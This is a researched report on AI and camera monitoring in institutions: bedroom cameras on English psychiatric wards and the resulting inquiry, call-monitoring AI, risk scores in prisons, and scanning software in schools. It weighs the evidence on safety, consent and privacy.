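Oxevision's software may correctly detect that a patient has been in the bathroom for several minutes, but most people who spend that long there are not harming themselves. Better image recognition would not help much if the camera does not show what the patient is doing.

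### Newer care-home and nursing studies

Some developers are replacing cameras with radar, which can detect breathing and movement without producing a picture. *Radar-Based Contactless Monitoring in Different Inpatient Nursing Care Settings* (2026) is a feasibility study, so it mainly addresses whether such a system is practical. A home would need a larger comparison to find out whether radar prevents injuries. Radar may be easier to accept in a bedroom than a camera, but it can still miss a fall or wake a resident with a false alert.

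Hospitals can also have people watch the video. *Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls* (2025) followed 448 patients in an American long-stay hospital, where technicians watched the video and intervened when they saw risky behaviour. Patients spent an average of 13 days under observation, and about half came off it because their behaviour had improved. A human watcher can immediately recognise a kneeling nurse, but costs more than software and sees much more of the patient's private life. A trial could usefully compare AI monitoring with both human video monitoring and ordinary checks.

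### Harms that the studies did not count

Outcome studies of Oxevision count events such as falls, assaults and self-harm. They miss harms that do not appear in incident reports, such as the paranoia that patients described at Broadmoor. The outcomes in the table also would not show whether a patient had stopped undressing in her own room. Christodoulou noted that many of the studies included no interviews with patients or staff.

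The main self-harm results also apply only to bedrooms. If a patient moved to a corridor or a shared bathroom to avoid the camera, bedroom self-harm would fall even though she was still injuring herself. Some patients' accounts in the CQC's review suggested that the technology could increase self-harm or change its form. Researchers would need to count incidents everywhere on the ward, and preferably ask patients about those that staff never saw.

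The 2024 self-harm study counted the hospital's routine incident reports, but a camera system could change how many incidents staff notice and report. The system would look worse than it is if it alerted staff to incidents they would otherwise have missed, and better than it is if staff relied on the screen and missed incidents because they went to the room less often.

Fewer hours of observation count as a saving in the economic models, but Donnelly noted that while fewer interruptions might help one patient sleep, another might go longer without seeing anybody and feel neglected. Malcolm and colleagues left out patients' quality of life, following the usual British method for evaluating devices, and did not list the time staff spend on false alerts as a cost.

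Staff relying too much on the system could be the most serious harm, and it is very hard to study. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reports four deaths involving Oxevision. One was the death of an 18-year-old in Essex in 2022. An official report after the inquest found that staff had missed critical checks and falsified observation records. Staff also do both on wards without cameras, so four deaths cannot show whether the system makes this more likely. A trial could compare how often staff carry out the required checks on wards with and without the system.

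Donnelly suggested that a trial could give the system to every ward, but to some earlier than others. A trust that had decided to remove its cameras could draw lots for the order in which wards lose them. Either way, researchers should compare everyone on the two sets of wards, including patients who refuse the camera. If they instead compared patients who accepted the camera with patients who refused it, they might mistake a difference between trusting and frightened patients for an effect of the software.

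## How objections to bedroom cameras on English psychiatric wards reached regulators

Patients had been objecting to Oxevision for about five years by the time the two statisticians gave evidence about it in July 2026. Complaining to ward staff had achieved little. National bodies began to examine the system closely only after current and former patients organised a campaign and a public inquiry into deaths in Essex then questioned the company and the hospitals.

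### How the cameras spread

The earliest installation in the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* dates from 2017, when the Oxford Health trust put cameras in six rooms on a men's acute ward. The trust hoped that patients would sleep better, have more privacy and go home sooner. In its report at the end of the pilot, it complained that the supplier should have been more open from the start. Staff had suspended testing twice, once stopping all use of the system until the company gave assurances about governance and security. The trust extended the system to seven more wards in 2022.

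Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys (TEWV), a trust in the north of England, wrote its business case for bedroom cameras in August 2019, with Oxehealth named as co-author. The document forecast savings of more than £1 million a year from a 20 percent cut in enhanced observations, the closer watch that staff keep on patients at risk. The trust's initial proposals listed no risks. Elspeth Devanney, a director of nursing at TEWV, told the Lampard Inquiry (2026) that this omission surprised her and that the savings never came. By then the trust was using the system on more than 50 wards.

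North East London NHS Foundation Trust (NELFT) began piloting the camera system in June 2021 in a seclusion suite in a men's intensive care unit. The safety report on the pilot is dated 4 June, so unless one of these dates is wrong, the trust can have had only a few days' experience of the system by then. In August it ordered the system for every inpatient ward at one of its hospitals, although it could not have learned much from a seclusion suite about how patients would feel about a camera in an ordinary bedroom. Its first written procedure required staff to tell patients and families about the cameras but not to get consent. If a patient objected, the clinical team would switch the camera off only "if clinically safe to do so".

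### What happened to patients who objected

In 2021, a patient whom the health ombudsman calls Miss B entered a psychiatric ward in Essex that monitored patients in their bedrooms with a camera system called Oxevision. According to *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, she said that staff never asked for her consent, the ward displayed no information about the system, and she got contradictory answers about whether it was recording her. She asked staff to turn it off in her room, and they refused. She stayed for another five or six months, and said in *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* that she had never been so unwell and that Oxevision "played a huge part in that".

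Another patient told Novara Media (*NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, 2026) that staff had treated her as "unreasonably difficult" when the camera distressed her. Staff who respond like this are unlikely to record a complaint, let alone pass it to the company.

In November 2021, Disability News Service reported concerns about Oxevision at Camden and Islington, a London trust. The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a charity run by people who have used mental health services, had already written to a parliamentary committee about round-the-clock surveillance in patients' rooms. The charity feared that hospitals would use cameras to make up for a shortage of staff. Oxehealth, the maker of Oxevision, then claimed a third of England's mental health trusts as customers.

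In April 2026, about five years after Miss B went into hospital, the ombudsman partly upheld her complaint against Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT). Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026) lists four failings: the trust had not sought her consent, given her adequate information, turned the camera off when she asked or kept sufficient records.

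EPUT had meanwhile admitted to the Lampard Inquiry that its staff relied on patients' "implicit consent" and that it "should have done better" at obtaining and recording consent, so Miss B's experience was probably not unusual. But she had to pursue a complaint for years to get a ruling, and a patient who assumed the camera was compulsory would have had no reason to complain.

### What the campaign and the national bodies did

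Stop Oxevision is a group of current and former psychiatric inpatients. Its paper *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) says that NHS England, which oversees the health service, had known about concerns for more than five and a half years, which would mean since early 2021. NHS England wrote to mental health trusts about vision-based monitoring on 7 September 2023, roughly two and a half years later.

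Trusts responded to the letter differently. East London NHS Foundation Trust (ELFT) reviewed its cameras and concluded that they complied with its existing rules on seclusion. By 18 October, NELFT had an opt-in policy that kept cameras in ordinary bedrooms off by default. It continued installing cameras, adding ten wards between then and mid-2024.

Stop Oxevision says evidence to the inquiry in October 2026 showed that its work had influenced the letter, and that NHS England later referred ten trusts to the CQC after the group conducted its own review. These are the campaign's own claims, but ten referrals would be a significant result for unpaid volunteers. The group has published a mock invoice to NHS England for 40 months' work, listing the hours as "inestimable". Its representative Hat Porter, who gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry (2025) in private, said members were repeatedly exposed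 to distressing material, including about suicide methods, and called this "not a sustainable way to be doing this".

In February 2025 NHS England published principles to help clinicians decide whether a digital technology is appropriate, effective and the least restrictive option. The CQC's *Brief guide* (2025) followed in August, eight years after the first cameras went up in Oxford. The CQC says it wrote the guide because people with experience of these systems had called them unjustifiable surveillance. Its inspectors now check whether staff have been trained, whether each patient has an individual care plan or risk assessment covering the technology, and whether patients still get enough care in person. Hospitals should not use the technology to cut staff numbers.

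Under the guide, inspectors look for consent or an assessment of the patient's best interests when a patient is not detained. For a detained patient, they look for whether the hospital followed the principles of the Mental Health Act code of practice and considered the patient's views. A hospital can consider those views and still overrule them, so the guide seems to protect detained patients less, even though they cannot leave.

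The CQC also regards these systems as a therapeutic tool. It does not want hospitals to use them like CCTV to guard against abuse, outside exceptional circumstances such as corroborating an allegation against staff. A hospital therefore could not easily justify a bedroom camera by saying it might catch violence like that at Muckamore Abbey.

In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened an inquiry into Oxevision, a camera system used in patients' bedrooms, according to *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms* (Weaver, 2026). The law firm Bindmans, acting for Stop Oxevision, had asked the ICO to examine whether the system collects, processes and keeps patients' data lawfully. About 40 percent of trusts were using Oxevision by then.

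### Who was responsible for what

| Body | What it covers | What it did about Oxevision | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Safety and sale of medical devices | Oversees the market for devices such as the vital-signs software | How a ward uses the system |
| CQC | Quality of care | Guide for inspectors, August 2025 | Regulation of the device |
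| ICO | Personal data | Inquiry, June 2026 | Whether the system makes patients safer |
| NHS England | National guidance to trusts | Letter, 2023; principles, 2025 | Individual patients' complaints |
| Health ombudsman | Individual complaints | Miss B ruling, 2026 | Patients who have not complained |

It makes sense to divide the work like this, since a specialist in medical devices may know little about consent or data law. But each trust decided for itself whether to put cameras in bedrooms, and none of these bodies had to decide that question before the cameras went up. The MHRA's role is also narrower than patients may think, because the alerts, which matter most in the disputed deaths, come from the activity software, which Oxehealth has not registered as a medical device.

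Hospitals must assess the privacy risks of bedroom camera systems. In a freedom of information exchange published by EPUT, the requester pointed out that the assessment they had found online expressly excluded anything the trust's own staff did with the data. EPUT replied that a separate assessment, updated in May 2024, covered use by staff. A patient who wanted to know who could watch her, and why, would have had to find out that this second assessment existed.

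Stop Oxevision accuses the national bodies of passing responsibility to one another. The table gives this some support, but it cannot show whether any of them were avoiding the issue or keeping to their own remit. Either way, a patient who objected to being filmed while undressing and to the lack of information, and who doubted that the alerts worked, had reason to approach three different regulators.

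### What the inquiry heard about consent and reliance

The Lampard Inquiry is investigating the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. Unlike the campaigners, it can require organisations to hand over documents. The inquiry had sent 583 requests for information by 22 January 2026, five of them formal notices requiring disclosure, according to its *Chair’s Response to December Submissions* (2026).

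At the hearings in October 2025, the inquiry's barrister asked Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy. She replied, "Possibly, yes", according to BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. She also accepted that the system might not suit everyone, but said it had helped staff respond in 1,774 incidents to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. The figure does not show how many of those patients staff would have reached in time through routine checks.

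Devanney's evidence in July 2026 showed how staff can start to ignore alerts. TEWV had set the system to notify staff whenever a patient left their bedroom after 9 pm, on top of its other alerts. Staff called the number of alerts "unmanageable", so the trust turned off the out-of-room alert to let them concentrate on the critical ones. Devanney said the volume had fallen significantly but was still fairly high. Senior nurses now survey three patients or staff on each ward every month, which is a sensible way to get feedback, though a ward could meet the target by surveying only staff.

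Under TEWV's policy, Oxevision must not replace contact between staff and patients. At night, however, staff use it in place of part of the hourly check on low-risk patients who have agreed. A nurse takes a reading on a tablet outside the door, and so does not have to go in if it is too dark to see whether the patient is breathing. Devanney said that this saves no staff time and is done only to let patients sleep, and that staff must watch anyone at risk in person. To take the reading, the nurse first gets a clear picture of the patient, which staff can also open on the monitor in the nurses' station. A patient who agrees to the reading is therefore also agreeing to be seen in bed, which a leaflet about pulse and breathing might not make obvious.

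Essex staff who gave evidence that month described wards where relying on a camera would have been tempting. One of the Lampard Inquiry's barristers said in her closing statement that every staff witness had spoken of staffing pressures. One witness said that staff who raised concerns about unsafe staffing were told that there was nobody else and they should get on with it.

### The deaths

Elise Sebastian was 16 when staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester in April 2021. A member of staff was supposed to be with her at all times. Her inquest heard that the Oxevision alerts for her room were muted and that she had been alone for 28 minutes. EPUT told the coroner that it had since changed the alert system.

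The camera did not cause staff to leave her alone, and the muted alert would not have mattered if they had given her the care she was meant to have. But the case seriously undermines the idea of Oxevision as a safety net, because the alerts and the staff failed at the same time. TEWV's experience also suggests that muting may not just be the fault of careless individuals, since staff who get too many alerts will look for ways to silence them. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) reports that other witnesses told the inquiry that staff had muted alerts or turned down the volume.

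Morgan-Rose Hart, the 18-year-old whose critical checks staff had missed and whose observation records they had falsified, died in 2022. Sophie Alderman, 27, killed herself at Rochford Hospital in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her illness had made her afraid of being spied on. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says in Hits Radio (Essex)'s *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* that there was no clear record that Sophie had understood the camera or consented to it, and that its alert function failed to protect her. This is her mother's account, not an inquest finding, but the inquiry can check whether consent was recorded.

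After another death, in March 2023, a trust dismissed three people. It told Democracy for Sale that the technology was never designed to replace the care and responsibilities of staff. That may be true, but it does not show whether staff used it as a replacement.

The inquiry heard that five EPUT patients monitored by Oxevision died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. That total cannot show whether the system made deaths more likely, but the individual cases show ways the system can fail, and a hospital can guard against these without waiting for a trial.

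### Which patients get a choice

The inquiry asked other trusts for evidence to find out whether the problems were specific to Essex. Their rules on consent varied widely. The table also includes South London and Maudsley (SLAM), which no longer uses the system.

| Trust | Ordinary bedrooms | Seclusion |
|---|---|---|
| NELFT | Opt-in from 2023; use ended on most wards after a 2025 review | On by default |
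| Oxford Health | Opt-in; staff can override if a patient lacks capacity and it is in their best interests | Staff ask, but can go ahead without consent under set conditions |
| ELFT | No cameras | No standard consent process; clinicians decide what to do about objections |
| TEWV | Night-time readings with the patient's agreement | Used when staff cannot take readings by hand |
| SLAM, until 2022 | One patient living apart from others, through a best-interests decision | Consent not sought; signs told patients about the camera, and they could object |

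Oxford Health now has Oxevision on 25 of its 26 mental health wards and says it has used opt-in consent since the first installation. Its staff can use the system without consent in seclusion if three conditions are met: doctors judge that the patient lacks capacity, the patient is refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others, and the whole clinical team agrees. ELFT has cameras only in seclusion rooms and says consent is "not always sought" because patients there are often too distressed for a meaningful conversation, and asking could delay monitoring or upset them further.

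People in seclusion therefore get the least choice. People whom police have brought to a hospital's "place of safety" for a mental health assessment get little more, since NELFT keeps its cameras on there too. Both groups would find it hard to complain because they may be in crisis or sedated, and someone in a place of safety may have gone home or to another ward a day later. SLAM's "Patient A" had even less choice, and for much longer. She lived alone for about three years in a specially created unit with the system in every area, and staff made the decision for her. The trust reported no problems with its use of the system, but she had no other patients to discuss it with.

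The campaign's successes have mostly helped patients in ordinary bedrooms. NELFT's 2025 review recommended phasing out the cameras in seclusion rooms and places of safety as well, but a paper the following January recommended keeping them there with stronger governance, and they are still on by default. There is a real medical reason for this, since staff may be unable to get near a violent or heavily sedated patient to take a pulse. ELFT's objection to asking in the middle of a crisis is also reasonable, but hospitals could often avoid the problem by asking patients on admission, or when they are calmer, what they would want if they were secluded.

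TEWV provides a hint of what patients do when they have a choice. Some of its wards have high opt-out rates, and Devanney said that many more cameras had gone out of use since the trust changed its consent policy. Refusing a camera is much clearer feedback than not complaining about one. But the number of cameras switched off is not an exact measure of opposition, because some patients may never have been asked.

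### End it, offer it or keep it as a safety net

At the hearing on 20 October 2026, Peter Mant KC, representing more than 70 bereaved families, asked the inquiry to recommend suspending the camera system across England. Brenda Campbell KC, representing other bereaved families, wanted an end to its use in bedrooms and wards. NSUN's *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026) argues for stopping use of the system immediately in all settings.

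The objectors' best argument is that a camera in a patient's only private space is a serious intrusion, so the hospital should have to show that it works, and research has not shown that. They can also point to NELFT, which had required opt-in consent since 2023. In 2025 its own reviewers found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Requiring consent may not help much if patients believe that refusing will count against them.

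The case for opt-in is that some patients want the system. A woman who has been woken every hour for weeks may prefer an infrared camera, and a ban would take that option away from her because other patients dislike it. Oxford Health summarised feedback from patients and staff as generally positive, although the analysis was limited in scope. Opt-in would be more convincing if someone independent of the ward explained the camera, including the clear picture staff see, and if patients could turn it off as easily as they agreed to it. It still leaves open what to do about patients who lack the capacity to decide, since "opt-in" can then mean that staff choose for them.

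Supporters of using the cameras as a safety net say that hospitals have to protect people who cannot or will not agree to monitoring. Their strongest example is a patient in seclusion who has just had a powerful sedative and will not let anyone touch him, since his breathing could slow dangerously. Devanney also thought that the clearest benefit at TEWV was on wards for older people, where the system tells staff that someone has got out of bed. But the vital-signs software raises no alarm, so a nurse has to keep taking readings. It also provides only two of the six measurements in NEWS2, the score hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. The case is therefore much stronger for using the camera for specific patients at specific times than for leaving one on in every seclusion room.

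Better trials would help, but as the statistician Christl Donnelly told the inquiry, privacy and safety are on different scales, so people will still have to judge how much of one to give up for the other.

The families first asked for an interim recommendation in December 2025. The inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, replied that she wanted more evidence before making one but would not hesitate if it became necessary. She then devoted much of the July 2026 hearing to the subject, and the Lampard Inquiry's *Hearings* page lists the October session as "The Interim Recommendations Hearing". Before the October session, she said she would act on any issue that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). She had not announced a decision when the hearing closed on 20 October, and does not appear to have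 published any interim recommendations since.

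## Records and audits of AI in prisons and residential schools

There have been few before-and-after studies of AI in prisons like those done in hospitals that put cameras in bedrooms. Most of what outsiders know comes from contracts, officials' emails, lawsuits and audits. These can establish what happened in one jail or to one prisoner, but seldom how often it happens. Most of the evidence on call monitoring is American, while the most detailed material on risk scores comes from England and Catalonia.

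### From a phone call to an intelligence report

American prisons recorded calls long before they used AI, but staff had time to listen to very few. According to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards*, LeoTech began marketing its call-monitoring system, Verus, in 2017. Verus uses Amazon's software to turn speech into text, and flags calls that contain keywords staff have chosen. Oklahoma's prison system signed a one-year, $1.07 million contract for Verus in March 2025. Staff there can choose words such as "kill" and "snitch", according to HPPR's *As Oklahoma prisons embrace AI, critics warn of risks*. A person reviews the flagged calls and sends anything serious to investigators.

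If the software flags a harmless remark such as "this heat will kill me", a reviewer can dismiss the flag, but the reviewer will probably never see a threat that the software transcribed wrongly. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five companies, including Amazon, and found that on average it got 35 percent of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 19 percent of white speakers' words. The software has very probably improved since, but a call from a noisy prison landing is harder to transcribe than the interviews Koenecke used.

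The jail in Suffolk County, New York, is the best-documented user of Verus because *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*, by Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski, drew on its emails and contracts. The sheriff had asked the federal government for $700,000, calling the system a key tool against gangs and violent crime. Between April 2019 and May 2020, the jail used it on more than 2.5 million calls, which produced 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls. Nearly all the calls led to nothing, though a single report could be very valuable if it prevented a killing. The false-alert rate can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out how many calls the software flagged.

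Officials searched calls for more than violence. They looked for the word "mara", which can mean a gang or just a group of friends, and regularly circulated a list of prisoners suspected of illegally claiming unemployment benefits. When one prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a COVID-19 outbreak and talked about contacting the media, a report on the call went to nearly a dozen jail staff and LeoTech employees. In Calhoun County, Alabama, officials searched for calls in which prisoners said the jail was clean, hoping to use them to fight lawsuits. A LeoTech executive then described this to another jail in a sales pitch.

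Suffolk's undersheriff, Kevin Catalina, said that the jail tells all prisoners about the monitoring, and that his office reviews its search terms every month and has never found a problem, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *U.S. prisoner surveillance tech faces crackdown calls* (2022). But the office is reviewing terms it chose itself, and the prisoner who wanted to call a reporter would probably have disagreed that there was no problem.

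Prisoners' calls to lawyers are supposed to be private. In 2015, a hack of Securus, one of the largest prison phone companies, exposed more than 14,000 recordings of such calls, as Eiger and colleagues recount. Audits in New York City later found over 1,500 wrongly recorded calls between prisoners and legal advisers, according to a newspaper report cited in a letter from the privacy group S.T.O.P. Securus says that users can mark lawyers' numbers as private and that it immediately deletes any "inadvertent" recordings. It has settled some lawsuits but denies recording protected calls on purpose. S.T.O.P. argues in *This Call Will Be Recorded, Monitored, and Used Against You* that mass monitoring has made such mistakes routine, whereas staff used to listen to too few calls to overhear many lawyers by accident.

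### Training on prisoners' calls and recognising their voices

In 2023, Securus began building AI tools from its archive of recorded calls. It trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, and by late 2025 was testing a broader one at locations it would not name, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. Securus president Kevin Elder says a large language model can detect when crimes "are being thought about or contemplated". Human agents decide whether to act on what it flags.

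Such a model might well tell a joke from a threat more reliably than a keyword search, because it uses the rest of the conversation. But its results are harder to question. An official can see that a call contained the word "mara" and ask whether it meant anything, but when a model flags two people as contemplating a crime, there is no single word to check. Accuracy figures for the pilot do not appear to be public.

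Prisoners are told that the phone company is recording their calls, but they are unlikely to know that it may train AI on the recordings. The only sure way to refuse is to stop phoning home. They may also have to pay for the monitoring. In October 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to raise its caps on call prices, from 6 to 11 cents a minute in state prisons, and to let companies pass on the security costs of recording and monitoring.

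Companies also sell software that recognises voices. LeoTech launched a product in July 2026 to catch prisoners who make calls with someone else's identification number, by agreement or under threat. The company says in its press release that qualified people review every finding before anyone acts on it. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, reports that the company offers on its product page to search all conversations for any uploaded voice and to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified". Both descriptions may be accurate, but human review is a weak safeguard here because two voices that the software has matched will sound similar to a reviewer whether or not they belong to the same person.

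The market for AI that monitors prisoners' calls is growing. Ohio set aside $1 million to transcribe and analyse every prisoner's calls from 2026, and the New Orleans jail announced similar plans in August 2026, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). S.T.O.P. (2026) condemned New York City's plan to renew its Securus contract at the Rikers Island jails for five years. In October 2026 the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, asked companies about using archived calls to build voice profiles of detainees and the people they phone. It had not decided how long to keep the profiles, according to Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees*. ICE had not yet bought anything.

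### An interview with a chatbot

Aida is a chatbot that interviews people arriving at a prison or jail. Its maker, Vant4ge, advertises that Aida "never gets tired", and argues in a white paper that prisoners open up to it more than to staff, whom many of them distrust. If that is right, a prison might find out sooner that a new arrival is suicidal. But the evidence comes from the vendor, and telling Aida more can also hurt prisoners, because it records every word and their answers may affect where they live and when they get parole. Eiger and colleagues point out that these interviews lack the confidentiality of a therapist's office.

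Aida also runs "veracity checks" that compare a prisoner's answers with known data. If a prisoner's file wrongly lists him as a gang member and he denies it, the software would log an inconsistency, and his honest answer would count against him. A human interviewer with the same file could make the same mistake, but might ask him about it. Eiger and colleagues, who saw Aida demonstrated at a trade show, could not establish where the known data come from, which AI models Aida uses or whether staff must approve its recommendations.

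### England's violence estimates

HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) estimates how many violent incidents prisoners across England and Wales are each likely to be involved in over the next year. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, an official description from April 2025, lists eight inputs: the prisoner's age and seven measures of past assaults in custody and time served. An estimate of 2 means that prisoners of similar age and history averaged two incidents in the following year. That is very roughly six times the average, based on the 327 assaults recorded per 1,000 prisoners in the year to March 2024.

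Staff see how much of the estimate comes from age and how much from past behaviour, so it is fairly easy to interpret. They may use it to offer a prisoner extra support. The estimate also feeds into a digital tool that recommends a prisoner's security category, which determines how secure a prison they go to. Staff used that tool for about 133,000 decisions in the year to November 2024. HMPPS says that a person always makes the decision and never relies on the estimate alone.

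HMPPS says the model predicts violence significantly better than a prisoner's past assault rate does, but gives no accuracy figures. It also checked that the model passes three tests for bias. One is that prisoners of similar age and with similar histories get comparable estimates, which is close to guaranteed because the model uses almost no other information about them. HMPPS says the model also passed a more demanding test, which is whether its inputs act as proxies that unjustifiably disadvantage particular groups. Prison Reform Trust (2025), in evidence to a parliamentary committee, objects that readers have to take this result on trust.

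Even a published result might miss bias in the records themselves. A model trained on Muckamore's incident forms would have had the same problem. If officers are quicker to record a shove as an assault when the prisoner is Muslim, Muslim prisoners will get higher estimates, and the next year's records will seem to confirm them.

The estimates are also weaker for some prisoners. HMPPS trained the model only on people who stayed in custody for at least 95 percent of the following year, which excluded most short stays. One suggested use of the model is assessing new arrivals, although the software warns staff that estimates for people new to custody may be less reliable.

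HMPPS lists several ways to challenge a decision, including the prison's complaints system, the ombudsman and the courts, but does not mention telling prisoners that they have an estimate. The Prison Reform Trust wants prisons to tell them in plain language, and an independent arbiter with the power to have inaccurate data removed. The Trust's advice service hears from prisoners who cannot get mistakes removed from OASys, the system that prison and probation staff use to assess the risk of reoffending and serious harm. Staff copy and paste from one OASys report to the next, so a mistake can stay on someone's record for their whole prison sentence and become difficult to trace.

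### A score that decides parole

Under a 2024 Louisiana law, prisoners can seek parole only if a computerised system called TIGER rates them as low risk. No official has to weigh the score against other evidence, and ProPublica reports that experts knew of no other state that uses scores to exclude prisoners automatically. The score does not include anything a prisoner has done towards rehabilitation, and its designers did not intend it for individual parole decisions. One prisoner, who cannot read or write, said in a letter he dictated to reporters that staff had told him "there is nothing I can do to change it".

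Parole applications then fell sharply, according to ProPublica's later reporting. The score was one cause. Another was that prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one.

The same score had previously helped some prisoners. In 2021 LSU, whose researchers worked on TIGER, described a man who left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low score. At that time, TIGER was one of several considerations. The law's fixed cutoff seems a bigger problem than how the score is calculated, because even if the score were more accurate, a prisoner just above the cutoff would have no way to make his case.

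### Two audits in Catalonia

RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, relies on staff much more than the English estimator does. Staff interview prisoners every six months and score them on 43 factors, including education, history of violence and addiction. The system rates each prisoner's risk as high, medium or low, and the rating goes into the report a judge receives when the prisoner applies for parole.

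*Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that two auditing companies published quite different findings about the algorithm, RisCanvi, in 2024. Eticas audited it from the outside, using interviews and public data on 3,600 people released in 2015, and found it unreliable. Dribia used the justice ministry's own data for 2015 to 2020 and found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, but found that RisCanvi underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people.

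Antonio Andrés-Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, replied to Eticas that the system had changed substantially since 2015. His reply is a good answer to Eticas's figures, but it does not address the company's finding that prisoners do not know the system exists or how it works. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials, so abolishing it might not help prisoners.

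In 2025 Andrés-Pueyo and a colleague compared RisCanvi's ratings with the prisons' records of violence, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025). Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid rating at the time, often because they had just arrived or their last assessment had expired. Many prisoners with a low rating had been violent. Some with a high rating had not, but staff may have prevented violence by watching them closely, so their ratings were not necessarily wrong.

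The Catalan justice department says that RisCanvi is right 75 to 80 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the predicted event is. If 20 in 100 prisoners became violent, a system that rated everyone low risk would be right 80 percent of the time and miss all 20. Officials do not have to follow RisCanvi's rating, but their own assessment matches it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. They may agree because the ratings are good, or because disagreeing takes effort and would look bad if the prisoner reoffended.

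Hong Kong's prison service has gone further with sensors, planning or testing wristbands that track heart rate and location and cameras that detect fights and self-harm, according to The Standard's *First smart prison at Tai tam*. The South China Morning Post reported that in one trial, two of the twelve cameras in a dormitory were in the toilet. When the news site Stand News published detainees' allegations about the first "smart prison", the service accused it of smearing and demonising the project (*Smart prison allegations unfounded*, 2021). Stand News closed a month later after police raided it over other articles, so detainees lost one way of reaching the public.

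### What the authorities hope to gain

Prison authorities face serious problems. Violence in prisons in England and Wales has increased overall since 2015, according to the government's *Rapid evidence assessment of safety in prison*. Prison Reform Trust's *The state of our prisons* reports that men there harmed themselves 55,974 times in the year to June 2025, the highest number on record. In the US state of Georgia, a prisoner shot and killed a kitchen worker in 2024 with a gun that investigators suspect arrived by drone. Oklahoma's prisons lost 7.6 percent of their correctional staff in four years and have not managed to fill nearly 300 funded officer positions.

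Software can plausibly help staff review prisoners' records. Before the violence estimator was introduced, English prison staff had to go through several screens for each prisoner and count incidents by hand, and they often ran out of time. HMPPS says staff now use the estimates to choose prisoners for support and wellbeing sessions. The estimator saves work, but that doesn't show that fewer people get hurt.

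Catalina makes the boldest claim of success, that Verus helped prevent 86 suicides in Suffolk County. The suicide rate in American local jails was 49 per 100,000 prisoners in 2019, so a jail holding 1,000 people would expect about one suicide every two years. Even an unusually dangerous jail would not have 86 suicides within a few years, so the figure may count the times staff checked on a prisoner after a worrying call. Some of those checks could still have saved a life, and a jail might reasonably think that worth the money. Verus costs up to 8 cents a minute, according to emails between LeoTech and sheriffs, which would be $48,000 a month at Suffolk's peak of 600,000 minutes. Cook County, which includes Chicago, considered Verus for detecting self-harm and decided it was too expensive.

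Technology also does not remove the need for staff. Bobby Cleveland, who runs an association for Oklahoma's prison employees, accepts that cameras and drones could help but asks, "Who's going to look at those cameras?" The Prison Reform Trust thinks carefully managed AI could give officers more time to rebuild relationships with prisoners, but warns that careless use in administrative work could produce inaccurate information faster.

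### Pupils, boarders and children in care

The clearest figures on pupil monitoring come from American day schools. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, used Gaggle, which scans pupils' writing and files in their school accounts. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed the district's records and counted more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including over 200 triggered by homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them, but pupils who had kept copies could show that it was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings. Officials said the software had also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

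If a third of alerts deserve attention, that is a much higher share than for the South Australian fall detector. But officials themselves judged which alerts were non-issues, and the figures don't count pupils in trouble whom the software missed. School staff interviewed in 2023 by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, said such software had identified some suicidal pupils whom they would otherwise have overlooked. The researchers found very few studies of its accuracy.

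Neither investigation gives an error rate for a residential school. Boarders use their devices in the evenings and at weekends, so they probably write more about their private lives, which could produce more false alerts and more real ones. Staff on site could check on a suicidal boarder within minutes, whereas a day school might have to send the police to a pupil's home. But if a boarder writes to her mother that a member of staff frightens her, the alert could go to that person's colleagues. Text-scanning software may also be of little use for pupils who communicate with symbols or signs.

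Children's homes in England may by law use monitoring devices only to protect children. The authority that placed the child must consent, and staff should tell the child in advance where practicable. The rule covers simple door alarms as well as cameras that interpret movement, so counting the homes that use monitoring would not show how many use AI. Results from adult care homes are a poor guide to how well such cameras would work in children's homes, if only because children spend much more time on the floor.

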